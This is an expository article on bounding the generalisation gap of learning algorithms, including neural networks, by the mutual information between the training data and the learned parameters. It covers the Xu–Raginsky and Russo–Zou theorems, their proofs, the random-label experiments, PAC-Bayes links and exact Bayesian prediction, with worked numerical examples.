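# Mutual information between training data and learned parameters as a bound on the generalisation error of neural networks

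## Training sets, learned parameters and mutual information

A machine-learning model usually does better on the examples that trained it than on new ones. The difference is the generalisation gap, and much of statistical learning theory consists of upper bounds on it. One family of bounds uses the mutual information between the training set and the parameters that an algorithm learns from it. Mutual information is the standard measure in information theory of how strongly two random quantities depend on each other. If the parameters reveal little about the particular examples, the expected gap must be small. Russo and Zou proved a result of this kind in 2016 for analysts who choose which measurements to report after seeing the data. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) extended it to learning algorithms in general. These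 bounds are appealing partly because older ones, which depend on how flexible a model is, give no useful number for large neural networks.

### Losses and gaps

A training set S consists of n examples Z_1, ..., Z_n, each an independent draw from an unknown distribution μ. In image classification an example is a picture together with its label. The learning algorithm turns S into learned parameters W, which for a neural network means the full list of weights. A loss function ℓ(w, z) scores how badly parameters w do on example z. The simplest one equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so that an average loss is an error rate. Two averages matter:

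- Training loss: L_S(w) = (1/n) × [ℓ(w, Z_1) + ... + ℓ(w, Z_n)]
- Population loss: L_μ(w) = the expected value of ℓ(w, Z) for a new draw Z from μ

The generalisation gap is L_μ(W) − L_S(W), and the expected gap is its average over S and any randomness in training. The expected population loss therefore equals the expected training loss plus the expected gap. Practitioners cannot compute the population loss because μ is unknown, so they estimate it on a test set held out from training. The excess risk is L_μ(W) minus the lowest population loss that any w in the model class reaches.

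A model with a small generalisation gap can still have a high error. If there are ten equally common classes of image, a classifier that labels every image "cat" errs on 90% of the training images and 90% of new ones, so its gap is zero. A second classifier that makes no errors in training and errs on 14% of new images has a gap of 14 percentage points, but it is a far better model. If the best classifier in the hypothesis class errs on 5% of new images, the excess risks of the two classifiers are 85 and 9 percentage points. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the classical theory's bound on the gap does not determine how low either error is in absolute terms.

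If the parameters w are fixed before anyone sees the data, the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the population loss, so the expected gap between the two losses is zero. Training chooses W using the training set S, and any expected gap is due to the resulting dependence between W and S.

### The algorithm as a channel

Training a network twice on the same data rarely gives the same weights, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A learning algorithm can therefore be described by a conditional distribution P(W|S), which gives the probability of each set of weights W for a given training set S. Information theorists call this a channel, with S as the input and W as the output. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalization Bounds* that in learning, the input distribution is given and the designer chooses the channel to make the population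 loss low, whereas a telecommunications engineer takes the channel as given and chooses inputs that send as much information through it as possible.

Mutual information rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution P departs from a distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = the sum over x of P(x) × log[P(x)/Q(x)]

For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if P gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Swapping P and Q can change the value. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.368 nats when P is the biased coin and 0.511 nats when P is the fair one.

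The mutual information I(S;W) is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of S and W and the product of their separate distributions, P(S)P(W). It is zero exactly when S and W are independent. It also equals the average over training sets of the KL divergence D(P(W|S)‖P(W)), which is often easier to use. Here P(W) is the distribution of parameters when a fresh training set is drawn each time. When W is discrete, its uncertainty can be measured by the entropy H(W), the sum over w of P(w) × log[1/P(w)]. Then I(S;W) = H(W) − H(W|S), the reduction in uncertainty about W from learning S.

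Later proofs rely mostly on two rules, the chain rule and the data-processing inequality. The chain rule splits mutual information into parts: I(A,B;W) = I(A;W) + I(B;W|A), where the last term, a conditional mutual information, is the information B and W share given A. The data-processing inequality says that if V is computed from W with no further access to S, then I(S;V) ≤ I(S;W). Rounding the weights, or keeping only the network's predictions on some fixed images, can therefore lose information about the training set but cannot add any. The inequality also applies to functions of S. Xu and Raginsky apply it to the list of training losses of every w in the class, which is such a function, and conclude that this list shares no more information with W than S does.

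### Three toy learners

Suppose that each label is a fair coin flip with no relation to its input, so that there is nothing to learn.

If a learning algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same w, then P(W|S) = P(W), so I(S;W) = 0, and the expected generalisation gap is also zero. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) uses this constant algorithm as an example of when the training loss is an excellent estimate of the population loss.

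Another learner stores the label of the first example and predicts that label for every input. Here H(W) = log 2 and H(W|S) = 0, so I(S;W) is 0.693 nats, or one bit, whatever the size of the training set. The stored label is always right for the first example and right half the time elsewhere, which gives an expected gap of 1/(2n), or 0.0005 for n = 1,000. If the learner instead stores the wrong label one time in ten, W matches the first label with probability 0.9 given S, while its two values remain equally likely over all training sets. This noise in training lowers I(S;W) to 0.368 nats, the divergence worked out above.

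The last learner stores all n labels, which carry n log 2 nats, or 693 nats for n = 1,000. To use them as a look-up table, it must also store the inputs. By the chain rule, I(S;W) is then the information about the inputs plus the information about the labels given the inputs, and the second term is still n log 2. This learner has no training error, but it can only guess on inputs it has not stored, so its generalisation gap is 1/2. It differs from the one-bit learner in its information per example, I(S;W)/n, which is the ratio the bound depends on.

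### Why the model class is not enough

Classical bounds do not depend on how the algorithm picks W. They use uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability over S, training loss and population loss differ by at most ε for every w in the model class at once. For two-class problems, the bound depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. In the version that Hellström and colleagues give, the gap between the two losses is at most the square root of C(d + log(1/δ))/n with probability 1 − δ, for some constant C. This is informative when n is much larger than d. When d exceeds n, the class can fit any labels perfectly, so fitting the training set is no evidence that the population loss is low. A related measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well the class can match random labels on the given inputs,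 on average, and it has the same limitation.

Large networks can have far more parameters than a network needs to fit any labelling of its training set. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, constructed a two-layer network with 2n + k parameters that can fit any labelling of n inputs of k numbers each. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, this is about 103,000 parameters. The main network in their experiments had 1,649,402.

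A network that can fit random labels in principle may not find that fit through ordinary training. To test whether it does, the researchers replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The results below are for training without data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

| Network | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
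|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Inception's generalisation gap is about 14 points on true labels and 90 on random ones, although the architecture, parameter count and optimiser are the same in both runs. Any valid bound that depends only on these must therefore be at least 90 points for both runs, which makes it useless for the run with true labels. Uniform stability, which measures how much the loss can change when one example changes, fails for the same reason because it takes the worst case over all data sets. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. On ImageNet, with about 1.2 million images and 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy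 on random labels with no retuning.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that training reaches only a small, well-behaved part of the class, since the same procedure also fitted random labels. The idea could still hold for one distribution at a time, if the class is restricted to the models that training picks on natural data. But *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives examples of overparameterised linear classifiers and neural networks for which uniform convergence provably fails even with this restriction.

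The debate is now about what the result means. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), the republished version of the paper, maintains the original position and proposes the experiment as a test for any measure of generalisation. A measure fails if it has the same value on natural and randomised data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that no rethinking was needed. It points out that a Gaussian process, a flexible model that is not a neural network, also fits partly randomised CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well. PAC-Bayes bounds, an older family that compares the learned distribution over parameters with a prior, also pass the test that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theorems still hold but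 large networks do not meet their conditions, so the theorems neither guarantee that these networks will generalise nor predict that they won't.

These readings differ over how surprising the experiment was, but on both, the flexibility of the class cannot explain the difference between the two runs. Gastpar and colleagues proved a version of this. If the training set is no larger than half the VC dimension of the class, any estimate of population loss that uses only the training set, the learned model and the class is off by roughly 1/8 or more for a large share of pairs of algorithm and distribution. Knowing the algorithm helps only partly, because an algorithm that learns well on certain rich problems cannot have a bound that is tight for every distribution. Bounds that depend on both the algorithm and the distribution can be tight, although the theorem does not guarantee that any particular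 one is.

I(S;W) depends on both the data distribution and the training algorithm. If a network fits n random labels from ten classes, its weights and the images together determine every label, so by the chain rule I(S;W) is at least n log 10, or about 115,000 nats for CIFAR-10. With true labels, the image nearly determines the label, so the same argument gives a lower bound near zero. This is encouraging, but it does not show that I(S;W) itself is small for true labels. If training is deterministic and both data and weights are continuous, I(S;W) is typically infinite for true and random labels alike, so it cannot distinguish them and fails Zhang and colleagues' test.

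### Weights and activations

The information bottleneck is a better-known use of mutual information in deep learning and is easy to confuse with this one. It concerns I(X;T), where X is a single input and T is the activity of a hidden layer when the network processes it. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, in which I(X;T) falls, and that the compression helps the network generalise. The evidence is still unsettled. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Saxe and colleagues found no compression with ReLU units, the common kind that output zero for negative inputs, and that Gabrié and colleagues later found some on suitable tasks. According to *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), many of the earlier measurements can't reliably show even whether a compression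 phase exists.

None of this bears directly on I(S;W), which concerns the weights and the whole training set. Either I(S;W) or I(X;T) can be large while the other is small. An untrained network with random weights has I(S;W) = 0, yet its first layer may preserve every detail of the input, which makes I(X;T) as large as it can be. Conversely, if the hidden layer of the look-up table in the toy example outputs only the stored label, it carries at most one bit about its input, while the weights hold n bits of labels.

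The classical information bottleneck is also formally linked to I(S;W). *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the bottleneck treats the encoder, the map from inputs to hidden activity, as fixed in advance, although in practice training produces it from the same data. By the chain rule, the information between the training inputs and their hidden representations is at most the fixed-encoder term plus the information between the training inputs and the encoder. The encoder is a function of the weights, so by the data-processing inequality the second term is at most I(S;W).

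## Deriving the bound from mutual information

Xu and Raginsky proved that the expected gap satisfies

|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W)/n)

whenever the loss ℓ(w, Z) on a random example is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ for every w. A random quantity X is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

log E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every real number λ,

where E denotes an average. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality, and a quantity with heavier tails fails it. Any loss between a and b meets it with σ = (b − a)/2. For an error rate σ is therefore 1/2, and the bound becomes √(I(S;W)/(2n)). Researchers still compare new results with this inequality: *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) lists it as the standard mutual-information bound.

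### The proof, line by line

Let S′ be a fresh training set that the algorithm never saw. For any fixed w, the average of L_S′(w) over fresh sets is the population loss L_μ(w). The learned W is independent of S′, so E[L_μ(W)] = E[L_S′(W)], and

expected gap = E[L_S′(W)] − E[L_S(W)].

Banerjee and Montúfar (2021) point out in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* that both terms average the same function. The first average is over independent copies of the training set and parameters, and the second is over the actual training set and the parameters learned from it. For the learner that stores one coin-flip label, the two averages are 1/2 and 1/2 − 1/(2n).

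The next step bounds how much an average can change when one distribution replaces another. The Donsker–Varadhan formula does this for any distributions P and Q and any function f for which the right-hand side is finite:

E_P[f] ≤ D(P‖Q) + log E_Q[exp(f)]

*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof using the ratio r = P(x)/Q(x). E_Q[exp(f)] is at least E_P[exp(f)/r]. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the log of this last average is at least the average of the log, which is E_P[f] − E_P[log r]. The term E_P[log r] is the divergence D(P‖Q), and rearranging gives the formula.

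The formula can hold with equality. For example, let P be the distribution of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and Q that of a fair coin, and let f be log 9 for heads and 0 for tails. Then E_P[f] is 1.978 and log E_Q[exp(f)] is log 5, or 1.609. The difference is 0.368 nats, which equals the divergence of P from Q.

For the learning problem, let P be the joint distribution of S and W, let Q be the product of their separate distributions, and let f be λ times the gap L_μ(w) − L_s(w). The divergence is now I(S;W) by definition:

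λ × expected gap ≤ I(S;W) + log E[exp(λ(L_μ(W) − L_S′(W)))]

The remaining average involves only an independent pair, which makes it easy to control. For a fixed w, the quantity L_μ(w) − L_S′(w) is an average of n independent terms with mean zero. Each term contributes at most (λ/n)²σ²/2 to the logarithm, so the n terms together contribute at most λ²σ²/(2n). This limit is the same for every w and therefore survives averaging over W. For λ > 0, dividing by λ gives

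expected gap ≤ I(S;W)/λ + λσ²/(2n).

The inequality holds for every positive λ, and the bound is tightest when the two terms are equal, at λ = √(2n I(S;W))/σ. Substituting this value gives √(2σ² I(S;W)/n). Negative values of λ give the same limit on how far the gap can fall below zero, so the theorem bounds the gap's absolute value. Hellström and colleagues point out that most proofs in this field combine a change of distribution, which adds a divergence term to the bound, with a concentration inequality for the easier distribution.

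### Russo and Zou's version

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, used the same argument for a different problem; a conference version followed in 2016. An analyst computes m estimates from one data set, looks at them and reports one. In their example, a researcher measures 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and reports the gene that correlates best with weight change. Let φ be the list of all m estimates and T the index of the reported one. If each estimate is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then

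|E[reported estimate − its true value]| ≤ σ √(2 I(T;φ)).

This is a generalisation bound when the estimates are the training losses of m models and T is the model the algorithm picks. If each loss is an average over n independent examples, σ/√n replaces σ, which gives the familiar form of the bound.

Russo and Zou's theorem assumes finitely many estimates, whereas Xu and Raginsky's allows a continuum of parameters. Russo and Zou also measure information about only the list of training losses, while Xu and Raginsky measure information about the whole training set. As noted earlier, the information about the losses is never larger, so Russo and Zou's bound is never weaker where both apply. Xu and Raginsky prefer I(S;W) because it is much easier to evaluate.

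Suppose an analyst measures 2,000 genes in 1,000 people, picks the gene whose measurements vary most, and reports its average level. In Gaussian data the sample means are independent of the sample variances, so this choice introduces no bias. Russo and Zou's bound is zero because it depends only on the information the choice carries about the sample means. But if the genes are statistically alike, the choice carries log 2,000, or 7.6 nats, of information about the whole data set, and a bound based on that information would allow a bias of 0.12 standard deviations.

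The constant in Russo and Zou's inequality cannot be improved in general. If the analyst reports the largest of m independent Gaussian estimates that all have true value zero, I(T;φ) is log m and the bound is σ√(2 log m). For m = 1,000, the bound is 3.72σ, while the reported estimate averages about 3.24σ. The ratio of the two approaches 1 as m grows.

Catoni published a related bound for losses between 0 and 1 about a decade before Xu and Raginsky's work, according to Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*. They suggest that Catoni's bound drew less attention partly because he did not emphasise what mutual information reveals about a learning algorithm.

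### What the premises rule out

The proof uses the independence of the examples when it combines the n terms into λ²σ²/(2n). If the training set contains each photograph ten times, only n/10 terms are independent and the bound grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Russo and Zou's general form doesn't require independent examples, but applying it requires working out how much the training losses fluctuate. The proof also assumes that new data come from the same distribution μ as the training set. If the distribution changes after training, the theorem does not bound the loss on the new one.

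Error rates satisfy the condition on tails, but not every loss does. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, and it has no upper limit. Several weaker conditions still lead to a bound. Banerjee and Montúfar treat sub-gamma losses, whose tails may be as heavy as those of a gamma distribution with scale c, and obtain the bound √(2σ² I(S;W)/n) + c I(S;W)/n. For losses with only a bounded p-th moment, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues obtain an information term that scales as (I(S;W)/n)^((p−1)/p). This gives the square-root rate when p = 2, but their bound also multiplies the training loss by a factor greater than 1.

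Xu and Raginsky's original proof has a flaw at this point. They reasoned that if the loss is sub-Gaussian for each fixed w, it must also be sub-Gaussian when W is random and independent of the data. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (2019) shows that this does not follow, and *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) has a similar counterexample. If the loss is w + z, with z Gaussian and W drawn from a Cauchy distribution, then the loss is sub-Gaussian for every fixed w but has no mean when W is random, because the Cauchy distribution's tails are too heavy.

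*Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning* (2021) objects that both counterexamples need unbounded losses. This is right for a single example, since any loss between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian whatever the distribution of W. But the step still fails for an average over n examples. If half the possible parameters have loss 1 on every example and the other half have loss 0, the training loss of a randomly chosen W is 0 or 1, and its spread does not shrink as n grows. The theorem still holds because the proof above uses the gap, which has mean zero for every w, so differences in population loss between parameters are removed before the averaging.

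The theorem is also limited to an average over training sets, in which positive and negative gaps can cancel, while a practitioner has only one training set. Xu and Raginsky therefore also bound the expected absolute gap, by √(2σ²(I(S;W) + log 2)/n). This bound is positive even when I(S;W) is zero, and Chu and Raginsky (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, call an extra term of order 1/√n unavoidable. For example, a classifier fixed in advance with a true error rate of 50% has zero expected gap, but its training error on 1,000 examples typically differs from the true rate by about 1.3 percentage points.

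### The price of high probability

For a guarantee that holds on most training sets, Xu and Raginsky show that the gap exceeds α in size with probability at most δ if

n ≥ (8σ²/α²) × [I(S;W)/δ + log(2/δ)].

To prove this, they consider running the algorithm on about 1/δ independent training sets. If each run failed with probability above δ, at least one would probably fail. A hypothetical monitor that knows μ picks the run with the largest gap. Together, the runs' outputs contain at most I(S;W)/δ nats of information about their training sets, and the monitor's choice adds at most log(2/δ). Applying the bound on expected gaps to the chosen run then limits how large α can be.

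The cost lies in dividing the information by δ. Consider an error rate and an algorithm whose information stays at 100 nats as the training set grows:

| Guarantee | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Expected gap at most 0.05 | 20,000 |
| Gap at most 0.05 on 95% of runs | 1.6 million |
| Gap at most 0.05 on 99% of runs | 8.0 million |

A classifier fixed in advance needs only about 1,060 examples for the 99% guarantee, because δ then enters only through a logarithm.

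In *Learners that Use Little Information*, Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017) derived a similar bound with a better constant. If the mutual information is at most d bits, a gap larger than ε has probability below (d + 1)/(2nε² − 1). In the example above, this reduces the required n from 8.0 million to about 2.9 million, but it still grows like 1/δ.

They also proved that this dependence is unavoidable. In their counterexample every correct label is 1, and the learner has a list of about 2ⁿ/n subsets, each containing half of all possible inputs. If some subset on the list contains every training input, the learner predicts 1 inside that subset and 0 outside it. Otherwise it always predicts 1. Its training error is always zero, but with probability between 1/n and 4/n its classifier errs on half of new inputs. Identifying the subset takes roughly n bits, but I(S;W) is only a few bits because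 it averages over training sets and this severe overfitting is rare.

Later work uses stricter measures of dependence to derive bounds that hold with high probability. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) derives such a bound from the chi-square divergence. For algorithms that protect their output with Gaussian or Laplace noise, this bound can be strictly tighter than the best earlier bound based on maximal leakage, another of these stricter measures.

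### Any algorithm, any reference distribution

The proof does not depend on how the algorithm produces W, so the theorem holds for every conditional distribution P(W|S), including those produced by stochastic gradient descent with early stopping, a search over settings, or a rule that picks weights at random. W need not come from an exact or approximate Bayesian posterior, and the model class need not contain the true distribution. Much of the literature calls P(W|S) "the posterior" even when it does not come from Bayes' rule, which can be misleading.

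The difficulty is evaluating I(S;W). It depends on P(W), the distribution of parameters over fresh training sets, and hence on the unknown μ. A standard remedy replaces P(W) with a reference distribution Q that someone chooses without looking at S. The logarithm of P(W|S)/Q(W) is the logarithm of P(W|S)/P(W) plus that of P(W)/Q(W). Averaging over S and W gives an identity that Banerjee and Montúfar call the golden formula:

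E[D(P(W|S)‖Q)] = I(S;W) + D(P(W)‖Q)

The last term is never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on I(S;W) for any fixed Q, with equality when Q is P(W). The learner that stores its first label has I(S;W) = 0.693 nats. If Q gives probability 0.9 to one label and 0.1 to the other, the left-hand side is 1.204 nats. The excess of 0.511 nats comes from the poor choice of Q and would disappear if Q gave each label probability 0.5. Xu and Raginsky also use the formula to design an algorithm that minimises training loss plus a multiple of this divergence, which leads to the Gibbs posterior.

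The same quantity connects the theorem to PAC-Bayes bounds. These apply to the training set at hand, on average over the random choice of W. To derive one, apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula to D(P(W|S)‖Q) for a single S instead of to the joint distribution. The remaining term is then the logarithm of an average over Q that depends on S. By Markov's inequality, that average exceeds its mean by a factor of more than 1/δ on at most a fraction δ of training sets. With probability at least 1 − δ over S, therefore,

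average gap given S ≤ [D(P(W|S)‖Q) + log(1/δ)]/λ + λσ²/(2n).

Apart from log(1/δ), this is the last inequality in the earlier proof, with the average I(S;W) replaced by the divergence for one training set. The bound now depends on the failure probability δ only through log(1/δ). This is consistent with Bassily and colleagues' counterexample, because the divergence is large on the rare training sets where their learner overfits.

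Another practical advantage of PAC-Bayes bounds is that anyone who knows P(W|S) and has chosen Q can calculate them. However, the user must either fix λ before seeing the data or add a small term to the bound to allow for searching over several values. Banerjee and Montúfar found two published bounds that are incorrect because their derivations omit this term.

Hellström and colleagues write that the core of the information-theoretic approach goes back to PAC-Bayes work by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson in 1997 and McAllester in 1998. They note that Russo and Zou saw the resemblance but developed their result largely independently.

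### The budget per example

When the loss is an error rate, the bound guarantees a gap of at most g only if I(S;W)/n ≤ 2g². The table shows what this allows for 60,000 training examples, the size of the training set in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its last column uses the inequality I(S;W) ≤ H(W), where the entropy H(W) is at most 8k bits, or 5.55k nats, for k parameters of 8 bits each.

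| Guaranteed gap | Nats per example | Nats in total | 8-bit parameters certain to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 300 | 54 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 1,200 | 216 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 30,000 | 5,410 |
| 1.00 | 2 | 120,000 | 21,640 |

A guarantee of 5 percentage points thus allows less than a hundredth of a bit per example. An algorithm that stores one full bit per example already has a bound of 0.59, which is worse than the gap between perfect training accuracy and coin-flipping. A thousand 8-bit parameters give at most 0.215. A million give 6.8, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. (When the information is in bits, a factor of log 2 appears under the square root, as in *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026).)

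Counting parameters gives only an upper limit on the information. If training ends at nearly the same weights whatever the sample, H(W) is small even for a large network. Russo and Zou simulated this effect with an analyst choosing among 1,000 noisy estimates, one of which had a true value above zero. As they raised that value, the analyst picked the same estimate more consistently, and both the entropy of the choice and the bias fell. They also showed that, with the training inputs held fixed, a classifier's predictions on them share at most d log(en/d) nats with the labels, where d is the VC dimension and d ≤ n. For d = 100 and n = 60,000 this is 740 nats, which gives a bound of 0.079.

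When the training error is zero, a sharper inequality applies. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that for losses between 0 and 1,

expected population loss ≤ 1 − exp(−I(S;W)/n).

Guaranteeing an error of at most 5% then allows 0.051 nats per example, ten times as much as before, and one bit per example gives a bound of exactly 1/2. A small training error still helps, because they also bound the expected gap by I(S;W)/n + √(2 × expected training loss × I(S;W)/n). With 0.005 nats per example and a training error of 1%, this gives 1.5 percentage points, while the plain square-root form gives 5. The square-root form is therefore looser than necessary for a network that fits its training set almost perfectly.

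The square-root bound can also be loose when the mutual information is tiny. For n = 1,000, the learner that stores one label has a generalisation gap of 0.0005, but its mutual information of 0.693 nats gives a bound of 0.019, about 37 times as large.

### High information without a large gap

The theorem also implies that a large generalisation gap requires high mutual information between the training data and the learned parameters. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) explains why with a game of guessing which examples were used in training. If a classifier makes far fewer errors on its training examples than on new ones, a player can guess better than chance by checking where it makes errors. The classifier must therefore retain some information about its training set.

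Networks trained on random CIFAR-10 labels are a good test, since they have no training error but misclassify about 90% of new images. The square-root bound implies that their weights carry at least 81,000 nats of information about the training set. The sharper inequality for zero training error raises this to about 115,000 nats, which matches the figure from the chain rule.

High mutual information does not imply a large generalisation gap. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, recorded to eight decimal places and all equally likely, and the correct label is 1 for inputs of 0.5 or more and 0 otherwise. A threshold classifier has a single parameter w and predicts 1 for every input at or above w. A reasonable learning algorithm sets w about midway between the largest training input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. With 1,000 training examples, the resulting classifier makes no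 errors on the training data and misclassifies about 0.05% of new inputs.

Now suppose the learner sets the ninth decimal of w to 5 and the tenth to 0, so that w lies between two possible inputs. It then writes the training set into the digits from the eleventh onwards. These extra digits move w by less than 10⁻¹⁰, while the nearest possible input is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ away. No prediction changes, so the gap stays at about 0.0005. But anyone who reads w to enough decimal places can recover every training example in order. The information is now log(10⁸), or 18.4 nats, per example, and the bound on the gap is 3.0.

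Russo and Zou's version does not help here. The training loss jumps up or down by 1/n as the threshold moves past a training input, so every training input and its label, though not their order, can be recovered from the list of losses for all thresholds. For 1,000 examples, leaving out the order reduces the mutual information by only about 5.9 nats per example. The remaining 12.5 nats per example still give a vacuous bound of 2.5, even though the classifier is almost always right.

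## Exact Bayesian learners, for whom prediction error equals information

The theorem for arbitrary algorithms gives an upper bound on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between training loss and population loss. An older result in Bayesian statistics also involves mutual information, but it is an equality. It holds for a learner who applies Bayes' rule exactly, and it describes how well that learner predicts new examples rather than the size of the generalisation gap.

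### Predicting the next example

So far the data distribution μ has been fixed and unknown. In the Bayesian setting it is one member P_θ of a family of distributions, and the true parameter θ is drawn from a prior. Given θ, the examples Z_1, ..., Z_n are independent draws from P_θ. The learner knows the family and the prior but not θ. Before each example arrives, the learner uses the earlier examples to assign a probability to every possible outcome. W still stands for whatever an algorithm outputs.

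The loss is the log-loss, or cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the actual outcome. An observer who knew θ would predict with P_θ, and no prediction does better on average. The excess log-loss of a prediction P̂ is therefore log[P_θ(Z)/P̂(Z)], and its average over Z is the divergence D(P_θ‖P̂).

An exact Bayesian learner predicts with the posterior predictive. After t − 1 examples, the learner finds the posterior distribution of θ by Bayes' rule and averages P_θ over it. Call the result M_t. Given the earlier examples, M_t is the distribution of Z_t for someone who does not know θ, and P_θ is its distribution for someone who does. The average divergence of P_θ from M_t is then, by definition, the conditional mutual information between θ and Z_t. The chain rule adds up the steps:

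total expected excess log-loss = I(θ;Z_1) + I(θ;Z_2|Z_1) + ... + I(θ;Z_n|Z_1,...,Z_{n−1}) = I(θ;S)

Haussler and Opper (1996), in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, give this identity and credit earlier statisticians with it. In data compression, the same quantity is the expected extra length of a code whose designer does not know θ. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, interpret the identity to mean that the learner can gain a nat of information about θ only by incurring a nat of loss on a prediction that needed it. If θ is one of 1,000 equally likely values, the total loss from not knowing θ cannot exceed log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however many examples arrive.

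The examples need not be independent given θ. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves the identity for sequences such as text, where each word depends on the words before it. The proof is the same, except that the observer who knows θ also uses the earlier words. For labelled data, the learner predicts only the labels, and the identity holds as long as the inputs carry no information about θ by themselves.

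The total covers every prediction made during training, but practitioners usually care about predictions made afterwards. When the examples are independent given θ, each one gives the learner no more information about θ, on average, than the one before it. The expected excess loss on the next example is therefore at most the average over the n training examples, I(θ;S)/n. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) proves this and extends it to other losses. If the next label carries J nats of information about θ, the best possible error rate is at most √(J/2) above that of an observer who knows θ.

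### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Before the first flip, an exact Bayesian learner gives heads probability 1/2, so the entropy of the flip is log 2, or 0.693 nats. For an observer who knows θ, the average entropy is exactly 0.5 nats. The learner's expected excess log-loss is the difference, 0.193 nats.

If the first flip is heads, Bayes' rule raises the predicted probability of heads to 2/3. The probabilities of the four possible pairs are then 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 for each mixed pair. This distribution has an entropy of 1.330 nats, while the observer's average loss over two flips is 1 nat. The total excess is 0.330 nats, and the second flip contributes only 0.137 nats of it.

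A predictor that always says 1/2 does equally well on the first flip but learns nothing from it. Its total excess after two flips is 0.386 nats, or 0.057 more than the exact learner's. The gap between them widens quickly (the table takes differences before rounding):

| Flips | Exact prediction, total nats | Always 1/2, total nats | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.386 | 0.057 |
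| 10 | 0.854 | 1.931 | 1.077 |
| 100 | 1.900 | 19.3 | 17.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.037 | 193.1 | 190.1 |

### What an inexact prediction costs

The extra cost has a general formula, which shows where the identity depends on exact inference. Exact predictions multiply into a single quantity, the marginal likelihood:

M_1(Z_1) × M_2(Z_2) × ... × M_n(Z_n) = M(S) = the average of P_θ(S) over the prior

This works because each exact prediction is a ratio, the marginal likelihood of the examples up to t divided by that of the examples up to t − 1, so everything in between cancels. The total excess log-loss is then log[P_θ(S)/M(S)], whose average is I(θ;S). The predictions P̂_t of any other learner also multiply into a probability distribution P̂ over whole sequences, but it is a different one. Haussler and Opper show that the difference adds exactly D(M‖P̂) to the expected total, which by the chain rule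 for divergences gives

total expected excess log-loss = I(θ;S) + the sum over t of the expected value of D(M_t‖P̂_t).

For the coin, a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 has no extra expected loss on the first flip. On the second, its extra expected loss is the divergence of (2/3, 1/3) from (1/2, 1/2), which is 0.057 nats. A predictor that uses the observed frequency of heads has infinite expected loss on the second flip, because after one head it gives tails a probability of zero, although tails follows a third of the time.

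For prediction error to equal information, a learner with an exact posterior must also average over it rather than sample from it. If the learner instead draws one value w from the posterior before each flip and predicts heads with probability w, its expected excess loss is 1/2 nat on the first flip and 1/3 on the second. The total is 0.833 nats, compared with 0.330 for a learner that averages. Sampling does worse because some sampled values are close to 0 or 1, and log-loss is very high when a confident prediction is wrong.

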